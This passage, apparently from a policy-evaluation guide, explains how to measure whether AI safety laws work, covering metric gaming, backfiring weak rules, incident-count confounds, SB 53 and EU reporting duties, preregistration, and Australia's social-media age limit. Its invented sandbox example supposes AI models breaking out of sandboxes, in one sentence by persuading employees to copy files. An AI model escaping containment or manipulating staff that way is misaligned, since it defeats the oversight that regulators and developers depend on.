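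The model still became somewhat safer, so a target can be worth having even when companies game it. But the evaluator shouldn't report the 90%. Evaluators can help guard against gaming by keeping a secret set and by choosing numbers that the regulated companies don't produce themselves. Filed documents are the easiest measure to game because the company writes them, while harm is usually the hardest because victims and insurers keep their own records.

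### A measure that can count against the regime

The measures so far can show little worse than that the regime had no effect. The plan should include at least one that could show the regime did harm, as the death count did for the drug in the heart-drug trial.

Even supporters of regulation acknowledge that it could do harm. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions slower technological progress and "regulation fatigue", in which weak rules reduce the appetite for strong ones. The essay finds the evidence on fatigue unclear, since weak rules might equally lead to stronger ones, and argues that the reduction in extinction risk easily justifies slower progress. An evaluator can record how many weeks a law delays harmless products, or how many services leave the state, without deciding whether that argument is right.

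Supporters can accept these drawbacks and still call the regime a success, but a loss of safety is harder for them to dismiss. If unregulated companies respond by doing less safety work, overall safety could fall even when every regulated company complies.

### How a weak duty can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model of two firms to show how weak safety regulation can backfire. A general developer builds an AI model with some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as summarizing doctors' notes, and can make it safer before selling it. The two firms share the revenue. The state can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or both, with penalties strict enough that any firm that stays in the market complies.

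The simplest version appears in an earlier draft, where Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a single number. Call the developer's level *d* and the finished product's level *s*. Revenue equals *s*, each firm receives half of it, and each firm's cost is the square of what it contributes:

developer's profit = ½*s* − *d*²

specialist's profit = ½*s* − (*s* − *d*)²

Without a rule, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns. Both firms stop at 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50 and each firm makes a profit of about 0.19.

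Now the state requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.40. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule lets the developer contribute nothing and rely on the specialist to reach 0.40 alone. This earns the developer ½ × 0.40 = 0.20 at no cost, slightly more than before. The specialist is worse off but still makes a small profit, so it stays in the market and complies. The finished product's safety level falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

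Without the rule, the same trick would have failed. The specialist would have added only 0.25, and the developer would have earned 0.125.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Product safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
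| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An evaluator who studied only the specialist under the 0.40 rule would correctly find full compliance and 60% more safety work, even though the product would be 20% less safe.

If the developer and the specialist split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety. The range widens to roughly 0.30–0.50 if the developer takes 80% of the revenue. Letting the firms negotiate their shares doesn't remove the problem. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue shares and found rules that backfire under all three bargaining methods they tried.

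The effect reverses and safety rises once the minimum for the specialist exceeds the level the market would have reached anyway, though the specialist may lose all its profit. If the minimum is too high, the firms give up on the product. Sufficiently strong duties on both firms produce a better result. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both firms earn more, because each can invest knowing that the other must too. A simple promise between them would not have achieved this, since the specialist would have gained by breaking it. Weak duties are not enough, even when they include the developer. Minimums of 0.10 for the developer and 0.45 for the specialist still produce a product with a safety level of 0.45. A duty on the developer alone never backfires in the model.

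All of this assumes that safer products earn more. If customers pay nothing for safety, the firms provide none without a rule, so a rule can't reduce it. The assumption is plausible when the customer is a hospital that wants accurate notes, but much less plausible when the harm falls on strangers, such as a break-in at another company, unless lawsuits or a damaged reputation cost the seller money. The fuller version of the model, which adds performance as a second quality, also assumes that safety work doesn't raise the cost of performance too much. Under those conditions, Laufer and colleagues prove that there is always some weak rule on the specialist that backfires.

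Nobody has shown that a real AI law has backfired in this way. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer says that the model doesn't measure any existing law, and compares the mechanism to food inspection. If restaurants have to inspect every ingredient and suppliers have no duties, suppliers may relax their own checks. The analysis also leaves out competition among developers, which could put a developer that cut its safety work at a disadvantage. SB 53 puts its main duties on developers, so the model gives little reason to expect it to backfire. The model is more relevant to rules aimed at companies that build applications, and an evaluator of such a rule should measure the safety of the finished product as well as the conduct of the regulated firm.

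### Selecting the final set

An evaluator needs one primary outcome, because if several rank equally, each side can claim victory on a different one. The evaluator should start with the outcome the claim names. If that is harm, it should remain the primary outcome, provided that enough cases will occur before the decision date and someone other than the regulated companies can record or check them. If either condition fails, the evaluator should move to warning signs, then to changed conduct, and so on toward filed documents, stopping at the first measure that meets both. The verdict must cover only what was measured, so a study of changed conduct can show that developers test for longer, but not that harm fell.

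Two or three secondary outcomes from other levels can help explain the result, but a regime that fails on the primary outcome still fails, whatever the secondary ones show. The last measure covers harm done by the regime, preferably somewhere the regulated companies have no reason to improve their numbers.

For the sandbox inspections, the primary outcome is still break-outs that reach an outside computer, with victims' records used to check developers' reports. The secondary outcomes could be the share of inspections that took place, the time developers take to close a security hole, and the number of break-outs developers contain. To measure harm done by the rule, the evaluator could count serious failures in models already on sale, since developers might take engineers off those models to prepare for inspections. If break-outs fall by 35% while these failures double, supporters and opponents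 will disagree about which matters more, so the plan should state beforehand how large a rise in failures would cancel the benefit.

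## Counting AI incidents when reporting and use are changing

Evaluators learn about most AI incidents from reports. If the number of reports rises, the technology may have become more dangerous, but people may also have used it more or reported more of what went wrong. The count mixes all three:

reported incidents = incidents per unit of use × amount of use × share reported

Suppose the sandbox inspections come with a new duty to report break-outs. All the numbers here are invented.

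| | Year before the rule | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that models spend in sandboxes | 10 million | 16 million |
| Break-outs per million hours | 10 | 5 |
| True number of break-outs | 100 | 80 |
| Share reported | 20% | 50% |
| Reports | 20 | 40 |

Reports double even though break-outs fall by a fifth and their rate per hour halves. Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that the rule had failed. Relying on reports alone can also make a rule look effective when it isn't. If companies fear punishment for what they disclose and the share reported falls from 20% to 10%, reports halve with no gain in safety.

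AI laws are particularly prone to this problem because many require incident reporting. The share of incidents reported then changes on the same day as everything else the law is supposed to change.

### Public databases and mandatory reports

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that volunteers build largely from press coverage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 related reports in the database in October 2025. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that also relies on the news. The monitor lists thousands of harms, according to *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026).

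Both collections include harms that no law requires anyone to report, but incidents that don't interest journalists will probably appear in neither. Publicity can also inflate the counts. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database wrote on its blog that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model", referring to scams that use AI-made imitations of real people. Four days later the Guardian ran a headline attributing a similar finding to a "study". Such headlines are likely to lead people to notice and submit more cases, even if the fraud itself has not increased.

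Mandatory reports depend much less on news coverage. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on California's public roads must report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. They must also report how many miles their vehicles drove autonomously, so an evaluator can calculate collisions per mile. Few other uses of AI have such a measure. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but employers don't have to disclose how many hiring decisions AI influenced.

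### What SB 53 and the EU AI Act require

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, a report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include how much people were using the model, so the reports alone aren't enough to calculate an incident rate.

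California's SB-53 doesn't require most AI incidents to be reported, because it mainly covers those involving death, injury or catastrophe. Advocates of stricter rules want the requirement to include less severe incidents, such as break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The law also excludes accidents, however severe, with models below its computing threshold, which Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains.

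The EU AI Act has two reporting duties. Under Article 73, companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident happened. They normally have 15 days, but only ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious harm to health, property or the environment also counts as a serious incident, as does a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Under Article 55, developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Neither duty covers near misses, because an incident must have led to harm or a breach of rights.

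In April 2026, Santoro expected the EU's reporting rules to take effect that August. The EU has since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, according to Observer's *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I* (2026), so reports about these systems will probably be scarce until then. The European Commission has also issued draft guidance on Article 73, discussed in a white paper by the software vendor RadarFirst (2026), and changes to the final version could alter what companies report.

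Researchers often prefer a wider definition of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* also distinguishes potential from actual harm. Counting near misses gives an evaluator more cases, and earlier ones, but it requires judging what could have happened, and two companies may judge the same event differently.

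| Source | What brings an incident into the count | What it mostly misses | Measure of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Press coverage and a volunteer's submission | Minor or unnoticed incidents | None |
| OECD monitor | Press coverage | Minor or unnoticed incidents | None |
| California collision reports | Any collision during testing on public roads | Other states and other kinds of AI | Miles driven |
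| SB 53 reports | Death, injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | Break-outs that injure nobody | None |
| EU AI Act reports | Serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights | Near misses | None |

California appears to have published no count of the SB 53 reports it received in 2026. The first annual summary is not yet due, and in August the state's page for it, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as filed. The first figure will have no earlier year for comparison, and the second may not be comparable with the first, because the recommendations Newsom released in November would widen the range of reportable incidents and cut the reporting deadline to 48 hours. If legislators adopt them, the count will almost certainly rise, whether or not safety improves.

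### A public-health approach to incident data

Epidemiologists have long had to work out whether a disease is spreading or doctors are merely testing more people. Abraham and colleagues applied epidemiological methods to AI incidents to sort each type into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". Sean McGregor, who introduced the AI Incident Database in 2021, co-wrote the paper, which makes its unflattering findings about the database more credible.

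Their main case is autonomous vehicles. The database contained 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and in 73 of the 128 months it had none at all. Incidents entered the public record an average of 170 days after they happened. The curve that the researchers fitted to the delays implies that half arrived within about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports must account for most of the average. Unless an evaluator corrects for the delay, the latest months will always look safer than they were. The correction is simple in principle:

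corrected count = reports so far ÷ share of incidents normally reported by then

If six reports have arrived for a recent month, and 60% of incidents normally surface that quickly, the best estimate is ten incidents.

To correct for use, Abraham and colleagues divided incidents by the miles that companies had reported to California. The mileage covers only December 2020 to November 2024, when the database recorded 39 incidents. Over 23.4 million miles, that is 1.67 incidents per million. The raw count was flat during this period and the rate per mile drifted down. They take this as a sign that growth in driving, rather than greater danger, explains the number of incidents. That may well be right, but a trend at least as strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time. Some of the 39 incidents also happened outside California, although the mileage includes only driving within the state.

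They did not correct the vehicle data for media attention, because they judged that bursts of coverage were too short to matter. They did correct the deepfake data, using the number of Google searches for the word. A month with search interest one standard deviation above average had 88% more recorded incidents than a month with average search interest and the same number of deepfake tools in circulation. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out no relationship.

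The most useful part of the study compares the database with the mandatory collision reports. The comparison covers 85 months according to the paper, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting didn't raise the correlation much.

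When the researchers assigned phases to each series separately, the phases agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Some disagreement was unavoidable, because in 46 of the months the state received collision reports but the database had no incidents. Even in the other 39 months, the phases agreed only 13 times. The two sources count different things, since minor collisions rarely make the news, but the result still means that press-based counts are a poor proxy for collisions.

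The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company, shows how badly the press-based count can mislead. The company suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions, which had been running at six to eight a month, fell to almost none, yet incidents in the database rose because the story attracted so much coverage. This also casts doubt on the decision not to correct the vehicle data for media attention. The fall in collisions doesn't show that Cruise's cars became safer per mile, because they had stopped driving.

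Abraham and colleagues also compared incidents in the six months before and after each of 17 events: eight regulatory actions, three fatal crashes, three company decisions and three new deployments. None was followed by a statistically significant change once they allowed for the number of tests. Only six of the 17 changes went in the expected direction. Incidents fell after the US road-safety regulator's first policy on automated vehicles in 2016 and rose after its second in 2017.

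The researchers suggest that companies react so quickly to a crash that the crash and the response fall within the same six-month period. Uber, for example, suspended testing within nine days of a fatal crash in 2018. A simpler explanation is that there were too few incidents to detect an effect. With 75 incidents in 128 months, an average six-month period contains about 3.5. A rule that halved the danger would prevent fewer than two, and the count often varies by that much by chance. The tests therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the eight regulatory actions worked.

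The same caution applies to the deepfake results, which an interested party could more easily quote. Abraham and colleagues compared the three months before each of 22 events with the three months after. They found a significant fall in deepfake incidents after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020 and none after the EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. They conclude that rules on platforms can work where broad legal frameworks fail. But the database recorded only about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in the period after TikTok's change, so the figure for those three months probably rests on one incident or none. Also, hardly any of the AI Act's duties applied when it entered into force.

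The paper is more careful about the data as a whole. It says that the database describes patterns of reporting, not true incident rates, and that current reports can't establish the exact likelihood of harm. The researchers also found that their statistical methods couldn't identify the phases without human judgment. When they read the press reports, they picked out Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as turning points. They say these mark changes in how much companies were driving, not in the risk per vehicle. They already knew the history, so this was an easy test of expert judgment.

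### Making the counts comparable

The simplest remedy is to collect a baseline from before the reporting duty starts. If California widens its definition, it could require developers to submit the newly covered incidents from the previous twelve months with their first reports. Old logs may be incomplete, so the evaluator should use the same kinds of logs to count incidents in both years and exclude any that only the new system could have detected.

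The definition should then stay fixed. If legislators change it, the state can publish counts under both definitions for a few years, for example six incidents under the old one and 45 under the new one. The severity scale should also stay fixed, with ratings published under both versions if it changes. In the vehicle study, none of the 75 incidents had the top severity rating, although at least two involved deaths, because the scale apparently measured national-security impact rather than injuries.

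Choosing a measure of use is difficult. Santoro lists three candidates for AI in hospitals: every output a system generates, every clinical decision in which a doctor responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which AI is active. Suppose patients come to harm in 12 AI-assisted cases one year and 15 the next.

| Measure of use | First year | Second year | Change in harm rate |
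|---|---|---|---|
| AI outputs | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | −38% |
| AI-assisted decisions | 40,000 | 60,000 | −17% |
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 10,000 | +25% |

With these invented figures, a supporter could report a fall of more than a third and an opponent could report a rise of a quarter, so the evaluator has to choose the measure beforehand. Harms per AI-assisted decision seems the best measure here, because many outputs never reach a doctor and an encounter may involve AI only trivially. As Santoro points out, though, this rate wouldn't show that AI caused the harms, because that requires a comparison with care that didn't use AI. The results should also include the total number of harms, since a rule that works by limiting use, as the Cruise suspension did, could prevent many injuries without changing the rate.

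The share of incidents reported is the hardest part to measure, because it depends on how many incidents go unreported. Abraham and colleagues recommend legal protection for companies that disclose near misses, and public support for independent databases that can check what industry reports. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, favors a hybrid system that includes mandatory reporting. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, argue for a standardized and independently verified system to track AI's harms. Independent verification would make it harder for companies to play down the incidents they report, but to estimate how many they leave out, the verifier would also need a source of incident data that the companies don't control.

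With such a source, an evaluator can borrow a method that epidemiologists use to estimate how many cases they have missed. It compares two lists:

estimated total = (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) ÷ incidents on both

In the sandbox example, developers reported 40 break-outs in the year after the rule. Suppose victims and their insurers recorded 30, and developers had also reported 15 of these. Developers therefore reported half of the break-outs that victims and insurers recorded, so the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 15 = 80. If victims and insurers also recorded 30 the year before, and only six of these matched the developers' 20 reports, the estimate for that year is 20 × 30 ÷ 6 = 100. Estimated break-outs fell from 100 to 80, even though developers' reports doubled.

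The estimate is rough when there are few matches. Four matches in the earlier year would have given a total of 150, and nine would have given 67, so we could not conclude from these data alone that break-outs fell. The method also assumes that incidents on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the second. Large break-outs probably appear on both, which would make the estimated total too low.

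Finally, somebody has to be able to match the incidents. Outsiders could not do this from California's annual summaries, which will give only aggregated data, as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reports. The Office of Emergency Services could match them itself or give an evaluator confidential access.

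## Fixing the measures and the analysis in advance

Evaluators who have already seen the results, such as the conflicting harm rates in the hospital example, will be tempted to choose the measure that suits them, often without noticing. Researchers in medicine and economics guard against this by registering their studies, which means depositing a dated plan where others can read it before the results exist.

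### What a registered plan contains

A US government guide, the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Preregistration as a Tool for Strengthening Federal Evaluation*, describes registration as a commitment to use specific methods and to report whatever results they produce. Without the commitment to report, a sponsor could register a careful plan and then withhold unwelcome results. The plan for the sandbox inspections would need eight entries.

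| Entry | Sandbox inspections | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Break-outs that reach a computer outside the company | Supporters switch to some other number that improved |
| Data source | Developers' reports, checked against victims' and insurers' records | One side drops the source it dislikes |
| Comparison | Frontier developers in other states, listed by name | A developer with an awkward record disappears from the list |
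| Model | Change in break-outs per million sandbox hours, with a 95% interval | The analyst runs ten calculations and publishes one |
| Smallest effect that matters | A 10% reduction | A trivial fall counts as success |
| Missing data | Developers that stop reporting stay in the analysis, with estimates from victims' records | The worst developers drop out and the average improves |
| Stopping date | End of the rule's second year | The analyst stops after a good month |
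| Amendments | Dated, with reasons, before anyone on the team sees the outcome data | Someone redefines a break-out once the count is known |

The last entry matters a lot for AI because the technology will change during the study. Suppose that after a year models start escaping by persuading employees to copy files for them, which the plan's definition of a break-out doesn't cover. An evaluator who hasn't yet seen the counts can amend the definition. The Office of Evaluation Sciences also allows later changes, provided the evaluator explains them and makes clear which results were exploratory. An evaluator who changes the definition at that stage should publish the count under both versions. Developers can also rewrite their own safety frameworks, so a plan that measures compliance with a framework has to identify the version by date.

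### Why twenty outcomes are too many

Suppose a rule has no effect at all, and an evaluator tests 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, which means accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm on each test. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

A rule that does nothing therefore has a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. About half of all false alarms will make the rule look good and half will make it look bad, so we can also calculate the chance for each side:

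1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 0.40

Supporters have a 40% chance of finding a significant benefit somewhere in the list, and opponents have the same chance of finding a significant harm, although the rule caused neither.

Outcomes in a real study overlap, which usually makes the risk lower than 64%. But evaluators also choose comparison groups and time periods. Four outcomes, three possible comparison groups and two time periods give them 24 results to pick from. Repeated checking also raises the risk. An analyst who tests the accumulating data ten times at the 5% level, and stops as soon as the result looks significant, has roughly a 19% chance of a false alarm on a single outcome.

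With one primary outcome and one planned test, the risk of a false positive is back to 5%. An evaluator who needs all 20 outcomes can test each at 0.25% (0.05 ÷ 20), which keeps the overall risk just under 5%. However, this makes it much easier to miss a real effect.

### Evidence from heart trials and Sierra Leone

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) and in 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onward (8%), when registration was becoming standard.

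The drop is very large, and it's what we would expect if researchers had previously chosen their main outcome after seeing the data. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and ordinary treatment for heart disease also improved over those decades, which left new treatments less room to show a benefit. Registration probably explains some of the drop, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

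Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel (2012) give more direct evidence, because they show what they could have claimed without a plan. They studied an aid program in Sierra Leone that gave villages grants for local projects and required women and other marginalized groups to take part in the decisions. Donors hoped the experience would make village institutions more democratic. The researchers randomly assigned villages to the program, measured hundreds of outcomes, and wrote down beforehand how they would group and test them.

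The analysis set out in that plan showed that the program improved local public goods and economic outcomes in the short run but didn't durably change how villages made decisions. The researchers then showed that they could have selected from the same results to tell two opposite stories about the program's effect on institutions, both wrong. "Safer AI" is about as vague as "stronger governance", and supporters and opponents of an AI law with hundreds of possible indicators could select results in the same way.

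### When the data already exist

Because nobody is likely to assign AI laws to states at random, evaluators will mostly have to rely on quasi-experiments. These estimate a law's effect from differences that arose without random assignment, such as one state adopting the law before another. Dee (2025) argues in *The Case for Preregistering Quasi-Experimental Program and Policy Evaluations* that these studies need preregistration more than randomized trials do, because the researcher makes many more decisions.

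Part of his evidence comes from an experiment in which the organizers gave 73 research teams the same data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About 17% of the estimates were significantly positive, 25% were significantly negative, and 58% were not significant. The organizers then coded the choices they could identify in each team's work, but those choices left 95% of the variation in the estimates unexplained. Even a reader who checks every stated method may not be able to tell why two honest teams disagree.

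Dee also reports a study of nearly 22,000 test results from leading economics journals. In two common quasi-experimental designs, suspiciously many results fell just past the threshold for significance, and too few fell just short of it. Another study found that median statistical power was 78% for experiments and 7% for quasi-experiments. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Registration can't raise a study's power, but writing down the smallest effect that matters forces the evaluator to check whether the study has a realistic chance of detecting it.

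Researchers seldom register observational studies. Dee cites an examination of plans in economics and political science, which found that only 4% involved observational data. One reason is that the data often exist already, so a researcher who registers a plan to analyze last year's incidents can't prove that they haven't looked at the data. Partly for that reason, some advocates of open research doubt that registration would convincingly improve these studies. Dee thinks an adapted form is feasible, but accepts that researchers still have to work out details such as how to clean data without compromising the plan.

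David Neumark (2001) avoided the problem in a study of the long-running dispute over whether minimum wages destroy jobs. The US federal minimum wage had risen in 1996 and 1997, and he committed himself to a detailed set of calculations before the government employment figures for that period were available. The evidence was most consistent with job losses among younger, less-skilled workers, but he warned that the limited data might not allow many significant findings. The study did not end the dispute, but nobody could reasonably accuse him of choosing his equations to fit the results.

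The same method works for an AI law if some of the data are still unpublished. Anyone who writes a plan today to count last summer's AI break-ins already knows about the Hugging Face breach, and would find it hard to keep that from influencing their definition of a break-in. The first summary of incidents reported under SB 53 would be a better basis, since outsiders don't yet know what it contains. If only old data are available, the evaluator can at least disclose which parts they have seen and ask someone else to hold back a portion until the plan is final.

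### Objections about cost and rigidity

The economist Benjamin Olken described the drawbacks of planning an analysis in advance in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans* (2015). The next test a researcher wants to run usually depends on the first result. Writing a complete plan therefore takes a great deal of work, because it has to cover every possible sequence of results, including the many that never happen. If journals demanded such plans for everything, he expected researchers to write simpler papers and miss some of what they could learn from the data.

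Evaluators can still explore the data under a plan, which restricts only what they can claim to have tested. If the sandbox study unexpectedly finds that most break-outs happen on weekends, the evaluator should publish that and test it properly the following year. The Office of Evaluation Sciences argues that a clear plan often saves money because everyone on the team knows what they are doing. That seems plausible for a short plan but less so for the exhaustive kind that worried Olken. He saw advantages in fixing one or a few primary outcomes and the main calculation, and a test of a law rarely needs much more.

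A harder objection is that an evaluator can register a bad plan. If the evaluator chooses a comparison that is too weak to detect anything, the plan commits them to an uninformative result. One of the studies of Australia's social media law had this problem.

### Australia's age limit for social media

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Companies face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. The law's evaluators surveyed children before it took effect and have published which outcomes they are measuring, so it is a useful precedent for evaluating AI laws, even though it isn't one.

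The eSafety Commissioner, the regulator that enforces the limit, also leads the official evaluation, together with Stanford University's Social Media Lab and an advisory group of 11 outside experts. A regulator that evaluates its own work has a conflict of interest. To reduce this conflict, eSafety signed agreements that let the academics publish their analyses without its approval.

eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), the methodology report, describes a study of 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with one parent. They are to answer five surveys over two years. Some children also agreed to let researchers track their phone use or see their school test results and medical records. In their published protocol, Stevic and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the Social Media Minimum Age Act on Australian young people and parents*, list the outcomes under five headings:

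- whether children lose their accounts or get around the limit
- their digital habits
- their physical, psychological and social well-being
- their families
- community attitudes

The evaluation's web page, eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation*, adds exposure to online harm and whether children seek help.

The order of events matters more than the length of the list.

| Date | Event |
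|---|---|
| November 7, 2025 | Date on the questionnaires and design papers submitted for ethics review |
| November 10, 2025 | Ethics committee approves the study |
| November–December 2025 | Baseline survey |
| December 10, 2025 | The age limit takes effect |
| February 2026 | eSafety announces that the design and questionnaires are on the Open Science Framework, a public registry |
| March–April 2026 | Three-month survey of a smaller group |
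| July 2026 | eSafety publishes the methodology report and the three-month results |
| November–December 2027 | Last survey |
| Early 2028 | Final report expected |

The first date comes from papers that eSafety (2026) released, which appear to be the evaluation's ethics file. Australia did this part well, since the papers suggest that the questions were ready before the baseline began, and the baseline can't be repeated now that the law is in force.

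It is less clear that eSafety fixed its analysis in advance. Its web page links to the registration but doesn't date it. An early version of the protocol, *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, gives the final number of participants, so that version must date from after recruitment. This alone would be a small fault, because baseline data can't show the law's later effects. But in July 2026 the methodology report still said that the registered analysis plans "will be published". On that wording, readers could not yet check whether eSafety had chosen its comparisons before or after seeing the three-month data.

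The plan also leaves many choices open. The methodology report lists five broad questions and doesn't rank one outcome above the others. Stevic and colleagues say that various statistical methods "may be used". Their main method for estimating cause and effect compares children who lost their accounts with those who kept or regained them, so it estimates the effect of a child's adherence to the age limit. Those two groups may differ in many ways, and the comparison could make a law that hardly anyone followed look beneficial. The law applies nationwide, so there is no comparison group outside it.

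Missing data will be a serious problem by the end of the study. eSafety expects about half the participants to drop out at each survey, leaving 450–560 of the original 4,121 pairs. It invited 3,036 children to have their phones tracked, and 127 were still taking part at the end of May 2026. If children who evade the limit are more likely to quit the study, the remaining sample will make the law look more effective than it is.

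### The three-month results and the 4.7 million accounts

In early 2026, long before these results came out, the Australian government cited the deactivation of about 4.7 million accounts as a sign of success. That figure measures what platforms did. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives a much more modest picture. Its survey compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, before the limit and three months into it.

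| Measure | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who agreed that most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only about a twentieth. This is partly because children can watch some content without logging in or borrow someone else's account. Most reported little or no change in well-being, and 65.4% thought the limit had made no difference to them.

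Platforms deactivated 4.7 million accounts, but children's use of social media changed little. The survey's figures for each platform add up to about 136 accounts in active use per 100 children before the limit and 110 after it. Even if platforms had closed every one of those 136, reaching 4.7 million would have required about 3.5 million children aged 10 to 15, and Australia has roughly two million. Much of the total must therefore have been accounts that children weren't using, second accounts on the same platform, or accounts held by people outside that age range. The government's number may well be accurate, but it is weak evidence of how many children stopped using social media.

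The main reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age (50.2%). eSafety concludes that the conditions for the law to work don't exist yet and that it is too early to judge whether the law can achieve its aims. That is a fair reading of a three-month study, but it would be more convincing with a date after which a lack of benefit counts against the law. Such a date will be hard to set because eSafety thinks some longer-term outcomes may take five to ten years to appear, while the evaluation lasts two. The official review of the law must take place within two years of the start date, so it may have to begin without the evaluation's final report.

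With several outcomes and no primary one, each side can cite the results that favor it. Supporters can cite the drop in accounts and changing norms among children, while opponents can cite the share of parents who don't know that their child is on social media, which rose from under a quarter to a third. eSafety applied a stricter test than usual, accepting a 1% risk of a false positive on each comparison, but 100 independent comparisons would still carry a 63% chance of at least one false positive.

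### Independent studies of the Australian law

In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act on adolescents' social media use*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed nearly every standard step for fixing measures and analysis in advance. They registered the study, published their analysis plan before collecting any follow-up data, and named two primary outcomes: whether teenagers used social media every day, and how long they spent on it per day. Because they were testing two outcomes, they halved the accepted risk of a false positive on each to 2.5%. They planned to compare teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16, who should be alike except that the law applies only to the younger group.

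The researchers recruited 436 young people, and 408 completed the survey three months after the limit began. The estimated difference in daily use at age 16 was about five percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, so the study could not rule out a large effect either way. Only 87 teenagers were close enough to 16 to count in the comparison. The researchers had planned the sample to detect a fall in daily use from 90% to 45%, which is far more than most people would expect from a new law in three months.

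An analyst without a plan could have chosen other figures from the same study. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. Subtracting one change from the other gives an apparent effect of about 17 points. A rough calculation that treats the four percentages as coming from separate samples gives a margin of error of about 13 points, so this result would have counted as statistically significant. With 12- and 13-year-olds as the younger group, the apparent effect shrinks to about 11 points.

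The 17-point figure may even be closer to the truth than the registered estimate. But believing that figure requires assuming that, without the limit, daily use would have risen as much among younger teenagers as it did among older ones, and nobody committed to that assumption beforehand. Barnes and colleagues describe the changes by age group but don't present them as the law's effect. They plan another survey twelve months after the limit began, and if they want to use the broader comparison then, they can add it to the plan before they see the new answers.

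Their other findings agree with eSafety's. More than 86% of the under-16s had used a restricted platform in the previous week, most of them through their own accounts. Luke Wolfenden, one of the researchers, told EducationHQ that their main recommendation was more rigorous, long-term evaluations.

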